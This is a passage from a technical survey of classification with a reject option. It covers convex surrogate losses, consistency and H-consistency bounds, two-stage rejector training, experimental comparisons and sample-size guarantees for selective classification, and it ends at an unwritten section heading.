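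### Two convex losses for a pair

For a pair (h, r), the true loss is

L = 1[y·h(x) ≤ 0]·1[r(x) > 0] + c·1[r(x) ≤ 0],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cortes and colleagues derived convex upper bounds on it in four steps.

1. The two terms are never both positive, so their sum equals the larger of them.
2. The first term is 1 only if y·h(x) and −r(x) are both at most zero. Their average, (y·h(x) − r(x))/2, is then at most zero as well.
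3. Multiplying this average by a constant α > 0, and r(x) by a constant β > 0, doesn't change any sign.
4. For any number u, the step 1[u ≤ 0] is never larger than the hinge max(0, 1 − u), so a hinge can replace each step.

The result is the max-hinge loss,

L_MH = max{1 + (α/2)(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − βr(x)), 0}.

Adding the two hinges instead of taking the larger gives the plus-hinge loss,

L_PH = max{1 + (α/2)(r(x) − y·h(x)), 0} + max{c(1 − βr(x)), 0},

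which is never smaller than the max-hinge.

Cortes and colleagues proved that the max-hinge is consistent for α = 1 and β = 1/(1 − 2c). As with the double hinge, its minimum reproduces the original cost table, this time multiplied by 3 − 2c. For c = 0.2 the multiplier is 2.6, and the input with posterior 0.70 gives these values:

| Decision | h | r | Loss if x is positive | Loss if x is negative | Expected loss | Divided by 2.6 |
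|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| Abstain | 0 | −0.96 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| "Negative" | −2.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.82 | 0.7 |

These constants don't work for the plus-hinge, because with them its minimiser never abstains when c exceeds 1/4. Minimising the expected loss directly shows that the plus-hinge needs α = β. Setting α = β = 1 gives the same cost table multiplied by 3.

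Cortes and colleagues also bounded the harm from an imperfect fit:

true excess ≤ 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) × surrogate excess.

The factor is about 2.1 at c = 0.2, 8.3 at c = 0.4 and 18 at c = 0.45, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1/2. This growth is an artifact of the proof, since the ratio of true excess to surrogate excess is never more than 1/(1 − c), which is below 2 for every c below 1/2. The ratio is highest when the classifier gives a negative label to an input with posterior 1 − c. The true excess is then 1 − 2c, and the surrogate excess is at least 1 − (3 − 2c)c = (1 − c)(1 − 2c). A cost near 1/2 does require a more precise rejector, because the best values of r approach zero from both sides. At c = 0.45 they are 0.10 for answering and −0.11 for abstaining.

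### Guarantees for restricted families

Both results concern minimisation over all functions, where a single score is enough. The case for a separate rejector rests on restricted families of functions, so it needs a guarantee that holds for such families. Cortes and colleagues offer one called realizable consistency, which concerns cases where some pair of classifier and rejector in the chosen families never abstains and never errs. A surrogate is realizable consistent if, in all such cases, bringing its loss close to the lowest value within the families also brings the true loss close to zero.

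The proof multiplies the perfect pair's h by ever larger numbers to drive the surrogate to zero. This can fail if r stays fixed, because the max-hinge contains the term c(1 − βr(x)), which doesn't depend on h. If c = 0.2 and the perfect pair has r(x) = 0.3 everywhere, the loss stays at 0.1 however large h becomes. The argument works if r can grow as well, and Mao and colleagues' later version explicitly requires both families to be closed under scaling.

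Even then, the guarantee covers only problems that a classifier without a reject option could solve perfectly. The example on the line is not such a problem, and the max-hinge fails on it. With c = 0.2 and the consistent constants, the lowest average max-hinge loss that any linear pair can reach on the 300 inputs is 0.52. A pair that rejects every input reaches this minimum, and any other pair that reaches it still rejects the perfectly predictable inputs at x = 2. The true cost is then 40 or 60, although a linear pair with a cost of 20 exists.

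A linear h that separates x = 2 from x = 3 has to be far below zero at x = 1. The true loss doesn't depend on h for rejected inputs, but the max-hinge still penalises the positive examples at x = 1. The double hinge has the same weakness. A separate rejector can therefore represent a better rule that training on a convex surrogate doesn't find.

### Experiments against the double hinge

Cortes and colleagues tested the max-hinge on seven public datasets. They used kernels for both functions, so that h and r could be curved and could come from different families. With second-degree features, for example, the classifier can abstain on an ellipsoidal region. Training is a quadratic program, as for an ordinary SVM. They split the data 3:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, repeated this for five random partitions, and varied c from 0.05 to 0.5. These are the test results for c = 0.25:

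| Dataset | Cost, double hinge | Cost, max-hinge | Rejected, double hinge | Rejected, max-hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 19% | 2% |
| Skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9% | 5% |
| Banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 7% | 4% |
| Haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 88% | 44% |
| Pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 6% | 70% |
| Australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 14% | 17% |
| Liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 40% | 98% |

The max-hinge had a significantly lower cost on the first five datasets, and its advantage held for most values of c. The printed entry for Pima can't be right, because rejecting 70% of inputs already costs 0.175. On the liver data, the max-hinge classifier rejected almost every input and did about as well as one that always abstains, which costs 0.25. The double hinge did worse than always abstaining on the Haberman data.

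The largest gains seem to come more from better predictors than from better rejection. On the cod data, the max-hinge classifier erred on 9.2% of all inputs and rejected 2.4%. If it had answered every input, it would have erred on at most 11.6%, still less than the 13.0% on which the double hinge erred after rejecting nearly a fifth of the data. The skin data show the same pattern. Tuning may explain part of this, since the max-hinge was tuned over 121 combinations of its two penalties, whereas the paper lists only 12 thresholds for the double hinge. A cleaner test would use the same predictor throughout and compare a threshold on its score with a learned rejector.

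*Boosting with Abstention* (2016), by the same three researchers, applies the idea to boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into one. Its algorithm adds a simple predictor and a simple abstention function at each round, and it outperformed two methods that threshold confidence.

### Learning only the rejector

Joint training means retraining the predictor. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) argues that in practice this requires starting from scratch with a special loss and architecture. Joint training is harder still for text generation because an input may have many correct outputs, and a stored reference answer can't show whether a new predictor's output is one of them.

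Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, met this obstacle in decontextualization, the task of editing a sentence so that it makes sense outside its passage. They kept a large language model fixed, judged 2,000 of its edits by hand, and found that 11% were wrong. Training the rejector is then an ordinary two-class problem, with a = +1 for a correct edit and a = −1 for a wrong one. The rejector takes both the input and the edit, and should accept the edit when the probability that it is correct is above 1 − c.

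They trained it on the smooth convex loss e^((α/2)(r − a)) + c·e^(−βr). If an edit is correct with probability p, the slope of the expected loss at r = 0 is

(α/2)·[p·e^(−α/2) + (1 − p)·e^(α/2)] − βc.

For zero to be the right threshold, this slope has to vanish at p = 1 − c. That fixes β once α is chosen:

2βc/α = c·e^(α/2) + (1 − c)·e^(−α/2).

Mohri and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the true excess is at most a constant times the square root of the surrogate excess. The bound is relative to the best rejector for the given predictor, so it doesn't limit the loss due to the predictor's mistakes.

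With c = 0.05, the system returned 88.1% of its edits, and 5.1% of those were wrong. With c = 0.07, it returned 90.6%, and 5.5% were wrong. (The paper's text pairs the higher coverage with the lower error rate, but its table doesn't.) A perfect rejector could return about 94% at an error rate of 5.1%. A second rejector, trained on the same judgements with the standard cross-entropy loss, returned about 64% at that error rate. A threshold on the language model's own score returned only about 40%, at a slightly higher error rate.

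Learning a separate rejector raised coverage from 40% to 64%, and changing the loss raised it to 88%. The second gain is less certain because the cross-entropy rejector's coverage varied by about ten percentage points between splits, and that rejector needed a threshold fitted on 250 examples, only about 27 of which were errors.

### When the second function is worth its cost

The rejector in this study was another large fine-tuned language model, and its labels, made by hand, apply to only one predictor. Mohri and colleagues also tested two image datasets, where the rejector's labels needed no extra annotation because each image has one correct class. They still set aside half of the training data for the rejector, which left less for the predictor. The gain over a threshold on the predictor's confidence was smaller on these datasets, probably because that confidence was a good guide to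 errors. The rejector also worked better when it received this confidence as an input.

A richer rejector can also overfit. The generalisation bound of Cortes and colleagues includes the usual penalty for the size of the predictor's family and adds one for the size of the rejector's family, weighted by 1 + c. A threshold on an existing score adds only one parameter to fit.

In principle, joint training lets the predictor ignore inputs that the classifier will reject and fit the others better. This helps only if the predictor's family is too small to fit both. For regression, *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) proves that ordinary training, which ignores rejection, leads to the best predictor if the family contains the true conditional mean. In Mao and colleagues' tests on three image datasets, training the predictor first and the rejector second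 beat joint training, with a loss of 0.94% against 2.22% on house-number digits. However, the joint version used a training objective that is hard to optimise, so the order of training may not explain the difference.

For a flexible predictor, a threshold on its own score is therefore the sensible starting point. A separate rejector is worth trying when confident answers are often wrong on held-out data and there are enough labelled errors to learn from. In the decontextualization study, each training split contained about 165 labelled errors.

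## What changes when there are many classes?

With two classes, the larger posterior determines the smaller one, so if one class has probability 0.8, the other has 0.2. With three classes, the remaining 0.2 can belong to one class or be split between two. Chow's rule treats these cases alike because it depends only on the largest posterior, but most surrogate losses treat them differently.

### Why a separate rejector is harder to train

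Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, studied what this means for a predictor and a rejector trained together, as Cortes and colleagues had proposed for two classes. Each class k has a score g_k(x), the predictor chooses the class with the highest score, and the rejector r(x) works as before. With exponential losses, a natural surrogate for an example of class y is

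L = e^(αr) · Σ_{k≠y} e^(α(g_k − g_y)) + c·e^(−βr).

For zero to be the right threshold on r, the slope of the expected loss at r = 0 must vanish for every input whose largest posterior is exactly 1 − c. When the class scores take their best values, the expected value of the sum is S = (Σ√η_k)² − 1, and the slope is αS − βc. The constants must therefore satisfy β/α = S/c, but S depends on the whole posterior. For c = 0.2:

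| Posterior | S | Required β/α |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.33 | 6.7 |

No pair of constants α and β works for both an input with posterior (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and one with posterior (0.5, 0.5, 0). If β/α = 4, the classifier rejects the first input, which it should answer under Chow's rule. If β/α = 6.7, it answers the second, with an expected loss of 0.5 instead of the 0.2 from rejecting. With ten classes, the required ratio ranges from 4 to 20, depending on the input. The most probable class still gets the highest score, so only the rejector fails.

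Ni and colleagues proved a similar failure for the logistic loss and tested it on synthetic data with eight classes. They used two values of β, one chosen to avoid false rejections and the other to avoid false answers. At c = 0.4, the classifier with the first value rejected nothing, and the one with the second rejected 29% of inputs. A threshold on ordinary class probabilities rejected 17% and came closest to the optimal cost. At c = 0.2, the classifier with the second value rejected slightly less than the probability threshold did, so the predicted excess of rejections did not appear at every value of c. Ni and colleagues left open whether any consistent loss of this kind exists.

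### Three losses that pass the test

Mao and colleagues answered this question in their paper on predictors and rejectors. They considered losses of the form ℓ·e^(αr) + Ψ(c)·e^(−βr), where ℓ is any multi-class loss for the predictor and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. The same slope calculation gives the condition

lowest expected ℓ at x = (β/α)·Ψ(1 − max_k η_k(x)).

The lowest expected value of ℓ must therefore depend only on the largest posterior. This rules out the multi-class exponential loss, whose lowest value is S. It also rules out cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, whose lowest expected value is the entropy of the posterior. That entropy is 0.50 for (0.8, 0.2, 0) but 0.64 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

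Mao and colleagues found three losses that satisfy the condition when α = β. The first uses the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

- The mean absolute error is 1 − s_y, where s_y is the softmax probability of the true class.
- The constrained hinge loss is Σ_{k≠y} max(0, 1 + h_k/ρ), where the scores h_k must sum to zero and ρ is a positive constant.
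- The margin loss is 1 − m/ρ, cut off below at 0 and above at 1, where m is the true class's score minus the highest other score.

The lowest expected value is 1 − max η_k for the first and third, and K times that for the second. Mao and colleagues proved that the true excess is at most a constant times the square root of the surrogate excess, so consistent losses of this kind exist.

However, they are awkward to use with neural networks. The sum-to-zero constraint does not fit the usual softmax output, and the margin loss is not convex. The mean absolute error is hard to optimise because its slope with respect to the true class's score is −s_y(1 − s_y). This is almost zero when the network gives the true class little probability, so training barely corrects the worst mistakes.

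### Thresholding estimated probabilities

Ni and colleagues recommended the simpler method of training with cross-entropy, treating the softmax outputs as estimated posteriors and answering only if the largest is above 1 − c. They proved that the true excess is at most √(2ε), where ε is the excess cross-entropy. As with the smooth two-class losses, changing c moves only the threshold.

Ni and colleagues compared this method with jointly trained rejectors on five public datasets, using networks with one hidden layer. Cross-entropy did at least as well as the alternatives on all five. On the yeast data, which have ten classes and only 1,000 training examples, the jointly trained classifiers rejected every test input even at c = 0.4. The cross-entropy classifier answered some inputs at the same c and was right on 77% of them. A one-versus-all logistic loss, which fits a separate two-class problem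 for each class, has a similar guarantee but did worse than cross-entropy on every dataset. Ni and colleagues suggest that its estimates were poor because they aren't constrained to sum to one.

The guarantee is less useful when the probability estimates are inaccurate, as they can be with flexible networks. Several researchers therefore looked for multi-class losses that, like the double hinge, don't require estimating probabilities.

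### Hinge losses and binary codes

*Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) gives three piecewise linear losses of this kind. It starts with c = 1/2, where Chow's rule answers only if one class has a probability above 1/2. In the table, u is the vector of scores, [v]₊ means max(0, v), and τ is a threshold.

| Loss | Value for true class y | Abstain when |
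|---|---|---|
| Crammer–Singer | [1 + max_{k≠y} u_k − u_y]₊ | the two highest scores differ by at most τ |
| One-versus-all hinge | [1 − u_y]₊ + Σ_{k≠y} [1 + u_k]₊ | the highest score is at most τ |
| Binary-encoded | [1 + max_j B_j(y)·u_j]₊ | any score is within τ of zero |

The first two losses are older, and neither is consistent for ordinary multi-class classification. If no class has probability above 1/2, equal scores for all classes minimise the expected Crammer–Singer loss, so the most probable class can't be identified from the scores. This isn't a problem with a reject option at c = 1/2, because the classifier should abstain on such an input anyway.

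Ramaswamy and colleagues designed the binary-encoded loss, which gives each class y a code B(y) of plus and minus ones. The classifier computes a vector of scores u and answers with the class whose code matches the signs of −u. Four classes need two scores, and the 26 letters of the alphabet need five. Without a reject option, a consistent convex surrogate for K classes needs at least K − 1 scores.

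For a lower rejection cost, the binary-encoded loss becomes

2·max(c·m, (1 − c)·m) + 2c, where m = max_j max(B_j(y)·u_j, −1).

The loss is 0 when the scores match the true class's code, 2c when all scores are zero, and 2 when the scores match another class's code. These values are twice the original penalties of 0, c and 1, as in the two-class constructions. With two classes, all three generalised losses reduce to Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss.

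The guarantees cover only rejection costs c ≤ 1/2. In that range, at most one class can have a probability above 1 − c, so the classifier only has to check whether any class does. At c = 0.6, two classes could both have probabilities above 0.4, and the classifier would also have to determine which is larger. A ten-digit classifier with a rejection cost of 0.6 therefore needs a different loss, such as cross-entropy.

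Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the three losses on six public datasets. With 20% of inputs rejected, the one-versus-all hinge had an error rate of 0.1% on the letter data, against 0.6% for the binary code and 1.4% for Crammer–Singer. On the vehicle data the rates were 8.2%, 13% and 24.6%. The binary code was slightly better on satellite images and tied on another. Its main advantage was speed. On the second-largest training problem, a forest-cover dataset, it took under two hours, compared with more than six for one-versus-all and thirteen for Crammer–Singer. But the binary code did poorly with linear scores, because each score has to separate one arbitrary half of the classes from the other.

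Abstaining also discards partial information about the label, which matters more with many classes. An input with posterior (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) is too ambiguous for a single answer, but the third class is unlikely. Zhang, Wang and Qiao (2018) therefore studied a "refine" option, which returns a short list of classes, alongside the reject option. Suppose a two-class list has a loss of 0.1 if it contains the true class and 1 if it doesn't. Returning the first two classes then has an expected loss of 0.145, less than the 0.2 for abstaining.

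### One yes-or-no question per class

When c is below 1/2, Chow's rule amounts to asking of each class whether its probability is above 1 − c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, treat each question as a two-class problem with unequal costs, where wrongly saying yes costs 1 − c and wrongly saying no costs c. Their loss is

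L = c·φ(g_y) + (1 − c)·Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k),

where φ is a two-class surrogate such as the hinge or logistic loss. The classifier abstains if no score is positive and otherwise chooses the class with the highest score.

For class k, the expected loss gives weight c·η_k to "yes" and (1 − c)(1 − η_k) to "no". The first weight is larger exactly when η_k is above 1 − c, so any φ that is consistent for ordinary two-class classification leads to Chow's rule. With the hinge loss as φ, the formula is half of Ramaswamy and colleagues' generalised one-versus-all loss, so that loss works for the same reason.

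The main benefit is the wide choice of φ, which includes non-convex losses such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z), for which φ(z) + φ(−z) is constant. Such losses cannot be used to estimate probabilities, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that they can help when some labels are wrong or when only positive and unlabelled examples are available. As with the double hinge, changing the rejection cost requires retraining.

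### Abstention as an extra class

Giving abstention its own score, and abstaining when that score is highest, also works with many classes: a network for K classes then has K + 1 outputs. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, derive the loss from the original costs. Let h(x) be the chosen output and y the true class. An abstention also counts as "not y", so the true loss equals

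1[h(x) ≠ y] + (1 − c)·1[h(x) ≠ K + 1] − (1 − c).

The last term is constant. Replacing each indicator with cross-entropy gives

L = −log s_y − (1 − c)·log s_{K+1},

where s is the softmax output. Mozannar and Sontag introduced this loss in 2020 for the related problem of deferring to a human expert. (Deep Gamblers, another loss for networks with an extra output, comes from betting theory.)

Take three classes, c = 0.2 and an input with posterior (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The expected loss is

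−0.70·log s₁ − 0.20·log s₂ − 0.10·log s₃ − 0.80·log s₄.

A sum of this form is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to 1.8, so dividing each by 1.8 gives the best output. The second row shows a clearer input.

| Posterior | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ (abstain) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.389 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.444 | abstain |
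| (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.472 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.444 | class 1 |

In general, s_k = η_k/(2 − c) for each class and s_{K+1} = (1 − c)/(2 − c). Comparing the largest class output with the extra output is the same as comparing the largest posterior with 1 − c, which is Chow's rule. This works for every c between 0 and 1, so the limit at 1/2 no longer applies.

In the same example, even if class 1 is certain, its ideal output is only 0.556, against 0.444 for abstaining. At c = 0.05 the two outputs are 0.513 and 0.487, so a small fitting error can make the classifier reject an input that it could label perfectly.

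### What an H-consistency bound adds

Ordinary consistency gives no rate and does not directly address a restricted family of functions H, such as linear models or networks of a given design. Mao and colleagues therefore prove H-consistency bounds, which have the form

true excess within H + M_true ≤ Γ(surrogate excess within H + M_sur).

Each excess is measured from the best function in H, and Γ is an explicit increasing function. For the (K+1)-output cross-entropy, Γ(t) = √(2(2 − c)t). Each M is a "minimizability gap", which is the lowest average loss that a single function in H can reach, minus the average loss from choosing the best function in H separately for each input.

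This gap can be large. For the 300 inputs on a line in the previous section, the lowest average max-hinge loss for a linear pair was 0.52, but choosing the best values separately at each of the three positions gives 0.17, a gap of 0.35. When there is such a gap, minimising the surrogate may miss the best linear pair, as it did there, and knowing the gap doesn't prevent this.

The theorem assumes that the scores at any single input can take any values. The surrogate excess and the gap then add up to the ordinary excess over all functions, so the bound splits the right-hand side of an ordinary excess bound into a part that better training within H could remove and a part that it could not. The bound is more informative than ordinary consistency, but it does not guarantee that minimising the surrogate within H finds the best classifier in H.

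The bound also does not show whether an optimiser gets close to the minimum. With finite data, it needs a further term for the complexity of H, which Mao and colleagues add. Their version assumes that the surrogate loss has an upper limit, but cross-entropy has none if the scores can take any value. All the losses in the inequality are averages over the same distribution, so a small surrogate loss on the training distribution gives no guarantee after a shift.

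Mao and colleagues use these bounds to compare a family of losses in which a parameter μ replaces −log s with (1 − s^(μ−1))/(μ − 1). The loss approaches cross-entropy as μ approaches 1 and equals the mean absolute error at μ = 2. Between these values, Γ contains an extra factor of (K + 1)^((μ−1)/2), which at μ = 1.7 is 2.3 for ten classes and 5.0 for a hundred.

### Training in two stages

These complications disappear if the predictor is fixed first because, as in the decontextualization study, training the rejector is then a two-class problem, whatever the value of K. In their two papers, Mao and colleagues first train a predictor h with cross-entropy and then minimise

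1[h(x) ≠ y]·e^r + c·e^(−r)

over the rejector r alone. If the predictor errs on inputs like x with probability e(x), the best value is r = ½·log(c/e(x)). This is positive exactly when e(x) is below c, as it should be. In the version with K + 1 outputs, r is the highest class score minus the abstention score, and the second stage learns only the latter.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the (K+1)-output cross-entropy is not realizable consistent, as defined in the previous section. They proposed a loss that is, but could not establish whether it is also consistent over all functions. Mao and colleagues proved that two-stage training has both properties. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the two-stage guarantees to systems that choose among several experts, with abstention as the special case of one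 expert and a constant cost.

### Results on images

Mao and colleagues ran the image tests cited in the previous section on three datasets, SVHN (house-number digits), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds). They trained deep residual networks for 200 epochs and set c close to the error rate of the best ordinary classifier, so answering every image would give an average penalty of roughly c. The table gives the average penalty over three runs, in per cent.

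| Method | SVHN, c = 3% | CIFAR-10, c = 5% | CIFAR-100, c = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| K + 1 outputs, cross-entropy | 1.61 | 4.48 | 10.40 |
| K + 1 outputs, μ = 1.7 | 2.16 | 3.62 | 14.99 |
| Joint predictor and rejector, mean absolute error | 2.22 | 3.64 | 14.99 |
| Two-stage, separate rejector | 0.94 | 3.31 | 9.23 |
| Two-stage, K + 1 outputs | 0.93 | 3.22 | 9.54 |

Two-stage training had the lowest abstention loss on every dataset, and the gaps were large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 0.1 points. Its two versions had nearly the same results, so the order of training seems to matter more than whether the rejector is a separate function or an extra output.

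On CIFAR-100, the classifiers trained with μ = 1.7 and with the mean absolute error both had a loss of 14.99%, almost exactly the loss from rejecting every image, which is probably what they did. Mao and colleagues attribute the poor result for μ = 1.7 to the dependence of its bound on the number of classes. But an upper bound doesn't imply that a method will do badly, and difficult optimisation is at least as plausible an explanation, since the mean absolute error failed in the same way.

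Mao and colleagues also report how often each method abstained on CIFAR-10. The (K+1)-output cross-entropy rejected 26% of images and erred on 4.3% of the rest. The two-stage classifier with a separate rejector rejected 23% and erred on 2.7%. The two-stage figures imply an abstention loss of 3.22%, not the printed 3.31%, and the figures for the joint method imply 3.79% instead of 3.64%. With these corrections, two-stage training is still ahead, but the joint method is clearly worse than μ = 1.7.

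Neither paper compares its methods with a threshold on the softmax probabilities of an ordinary network. Both cite Cao and colleagues (2022), who found that thresholding did worse than losses with an extra output. But the two-stage methods start from an ordinary network, so without that comparison we cannot tell from the table how much of their advantage comes from the learned rejector and how much from a better predictor.

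## How much data does a reliable reject option need?

A consistent surrogate leads to Chow's rule if the data are unlimited. A classifier trained on n examples only approximates the rule, and how closely it does so depends heavily on how many inputs have posteriors near c or 1 − c, where the rule changes its decision. In this section, training and test data come from the same distribution, since guarantees without that assumption need different methods.

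### Inputs near the thresholds

When abstaining incurs a loss of c = 0.2, an input with posterior 0.5 is easy to handle, because guessing has a much higher expected loss of 0.5. An input with posterior 0.79 is harder, because it requires a precise estimate to tell that abstaining is slightly better than answering, although the wrong choice adds only 0.01 to the expected loss.

Bartlett and Wegkamp limit the number of such inputs with a margin condition. It requires constants A and α such that, for every t > 0,

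P(|η(X) − c| ≤ t) ≤ A·t^α and P(|η(X) − (1 − c)| ≤ t) ≤ A·t^α.

Wegkamp and Yuan explain that the condition allows any distribution when the exponent α is 0. It holds with α = 1 if the posterior has a density near the two thresholds, and α = ∞ means that the posterior essentially never comes close to either of them. The number of inputs with posteriors near 1/2 matters for a classifier that must always answer, but not for one that can abstain.

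Suppose that training minimises the average double hinge loss over a family F of bounded functions. Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that the expected surrogate excess is then at most twice the smallest excess in F, plus a constant times

n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+p(1+α))).

Here p measures how rich F is. Approximating every member of F to within ε takes some number of functions, and the logarithm of that number may grow no faster than ε^(−p) as ε shrinks, so a finite family has p = 0. The table shows the rate for two values of p, and how many times more data is needed to shrink this term tenfold.

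| α | Rate, p = 0 | Extra data | Rate, p = 1 | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times | n^(−2/5) | 316 times |
| 3 | n^(−4/5) | 18 times | n^(−4/9) | 178 times |
| ∞ | n^(−1) | 10 times | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |

The rate improves because the data can compare two score functions more precisely when few posteriors lie near the thresholds. In that case, a function whose expected loss is only ε above the minimum must give most inputs nearly the best score. Its loss then differs from the optimal loss on few examples, and the variance of the difference is at most of order ε^β, where β = α/(1 + α). Over n examples, the average difference has a sampling error of about √(ε^β/n). Training can rule the function out once ε exceeds this error, which happens at about ε = n^(−1/(2−β)). This is the rate in the table for a finite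 family.

The guarantee has practical limits. Nobody can determine α from a finite sample, because it depends on the unknown posterior. The smallest excess in F doesn't shrink as n grows, so a fast rate helps little if F fits badly. Bartlett and Wegkamp also note that SVMs trained with a penalty instead of a fixed bound on the functions need further analysis.

### Fast rates without the margin condition

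A learner can also get a fast rate by abstaining where the data can't settle which of two classifiers is better. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, proved this for any distribution. They consider a class F of ordinary two-class classifiers with VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that F can label in every possible way. A learner that must always answer can, in general, only guarantee an error rate within about √(d/n) of the best classifier in F. If abstaining costs c = 1/2 − g, their learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an excess cost over that classifier of at most a constant times

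(d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (n·g).

The result holds for any g above zero, so it covers a rejection cost of 0.49, just below the expected loss of a coin flip.

The slow rate arises when two classifiers f and h have almost the same error rate but disagree on many inputs. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate on those inputs is exactly 1/2. Abstaining there costs slightly less. A rule that answers where f and h agree and abstains elsewhere therefore has a cost of

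(error of f + error of h)/2 − g·P(f and h disagree).

Suppose f errs on 15.0% of inputs and h on 15.2%, and they disagree on 20%. If each abstention incurs a loss of c = 0.49, the combined rule, which abstains when f and h disagree, has an expected loss of 15.1% − 0.2% = 14.9%, lower than either classifier's error rate. Without abstaining, the learner would have to identify the better classifier, and it takes about 50,000 examples for the gap between their error rates to equal one standard error.

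Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm uses this idea. On half of the data, it finds the classifier with the fewest errors and lists all those whose error counts are too close to the minimum to rule out. It pairs the best classifier with each one on the list, forms each pair's combined rule, and uses the other half of the data to choose the rule with the lowest loss.

Because of the factor 1/g, the benefit takes more examples to appear when the penalty for abstaining is high. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than √(d/n) only when n is above d/g², which is 100d at c = 0.4 and 10,000d at c = 0.49. With fewer examples, the learner still does about as well as the usual guarantee, even if a coin flip replaces each abstention.

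The guarantee is relative to the best classifier that always answers, which is a weaker target than Chow's rule. If that classifier errs on 30% of inputs and c = 0.1, rejecting everything already meets the guarantee. The algorithm also has to find the classifier with the fewest errors, which is usually NP-hard, so the result shows what is statistically possible but doesn't give a practical method.

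### Classifiers that never err

Some users want a classifier that makes no errors when it answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied when this is possible. They assume that an unknown function in a known class produces the labels without noise. The functions in this class that fit every training example form the "version space", which therefore always includes the true function. The classifier answers where all functions in the version space agree and abstains elsewhere.

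Such a classifier can't err, because the true function agrees with every answer it gives. No other error-free method can answer more inputs, because where two functions in the version space disagree, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

Suppose each input is a point on a line and is positive if it is at or above an unknown threshold θ. The negative examples are at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.42, and the positive ones are at 0.47, 0.80 and 0.93. Every θ above 0.42 and up to 0.47 fits these examples, so the classifier answers "negative" up to 0.42 and "positive" from 0.47, and abstains in between.

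The gap shrinks quickly with more data. Suppose we draw n + 1 inputs from any distribution, set one aside at random and train the classifier on the other n. It rejects the held-out input only if that input is closer to θ than every other input on its side. At most two of the n + 1 inputs meet this condition, one on each side, so the chance of rejecting a new input is at most 2/(n + 1). The bound is 2% with 99 examples and 0.2% with 999.

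Larger classes need far more data. For a class of N functions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the rejected share is at most of order (N + log(1/δ))/n. The error bound for ordinary noise-free learning has log N in place of N, so for a thousand functions that term is about 7 instead of 1,000. The difference arises because an error-free classifier may have to rule out almost every wrong function, while an ordinary learner only needs to find one good one. They also give a class for which no method can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

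Coverage can fall to zero when the class is infinite. This happens if we replace the thresholds with intervals, so that inputs are positive inside one interval and negative outside it, and every training example is negative. For any unseen input, a tiny positive interval around it fits the data, and so does one that excludes it. The classifier therefore has to reject every new input, however many examples it has, even though always answering "negative" might never be wrong.

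Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions have the same problem. If the inputs lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for some distributions an error-free linear classifier must reject everything. But when the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussians, the rejected share shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

### Matching the best classifier when labels are noisy

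With noisy labels, even knowing the true posterior can't prevent errors. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore aim only to match the decisions of the best classifier in the class on every input that gets an answer. Their method keeps all classifiers whose training error is within some tolerance of the lowest and answers only where they all agree. If the tolerance is wide enough, the best classifier is very likely among those kept. The rejected share shrinks with more data if near-optimal classifiers rarely disagree with the best one.

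The tolerance for n examples is

4·√(2(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(8/δ))/n).

For a linear classifier with two features (d = 3) and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is about 2.6 at n = 100. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the method keeps every classifier and rejects every input. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 takes about 135,000 examples.

El-Yaniv and Wiener turned the idea into a practical score, the "disbelief index". For each new input, they retrain the classifier while forcing it to give the opposite label, and measure how much the training error rises. A small rise means the data barely support the original label, so the classifier should reject the inputs with the smallest rise first. They tested the index with linear SVMs on six medical datasets, using 100 training examples each time. It ranked inputs better than distance from the decision boundary on five datasets and equally well on the sixth. On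 the Pima diabetes data, rejecting more inputs by the index reduced the error rate to zero, while rejecting by distance never brought it below 8%.

These gains are not guaranteed, because the version with a provable guarantee would abstain on every input at this sample size. The index is also slow to compute, since it retrains the SVM for every test input on each of 11 resampled training sets.

### How much abstaining can save

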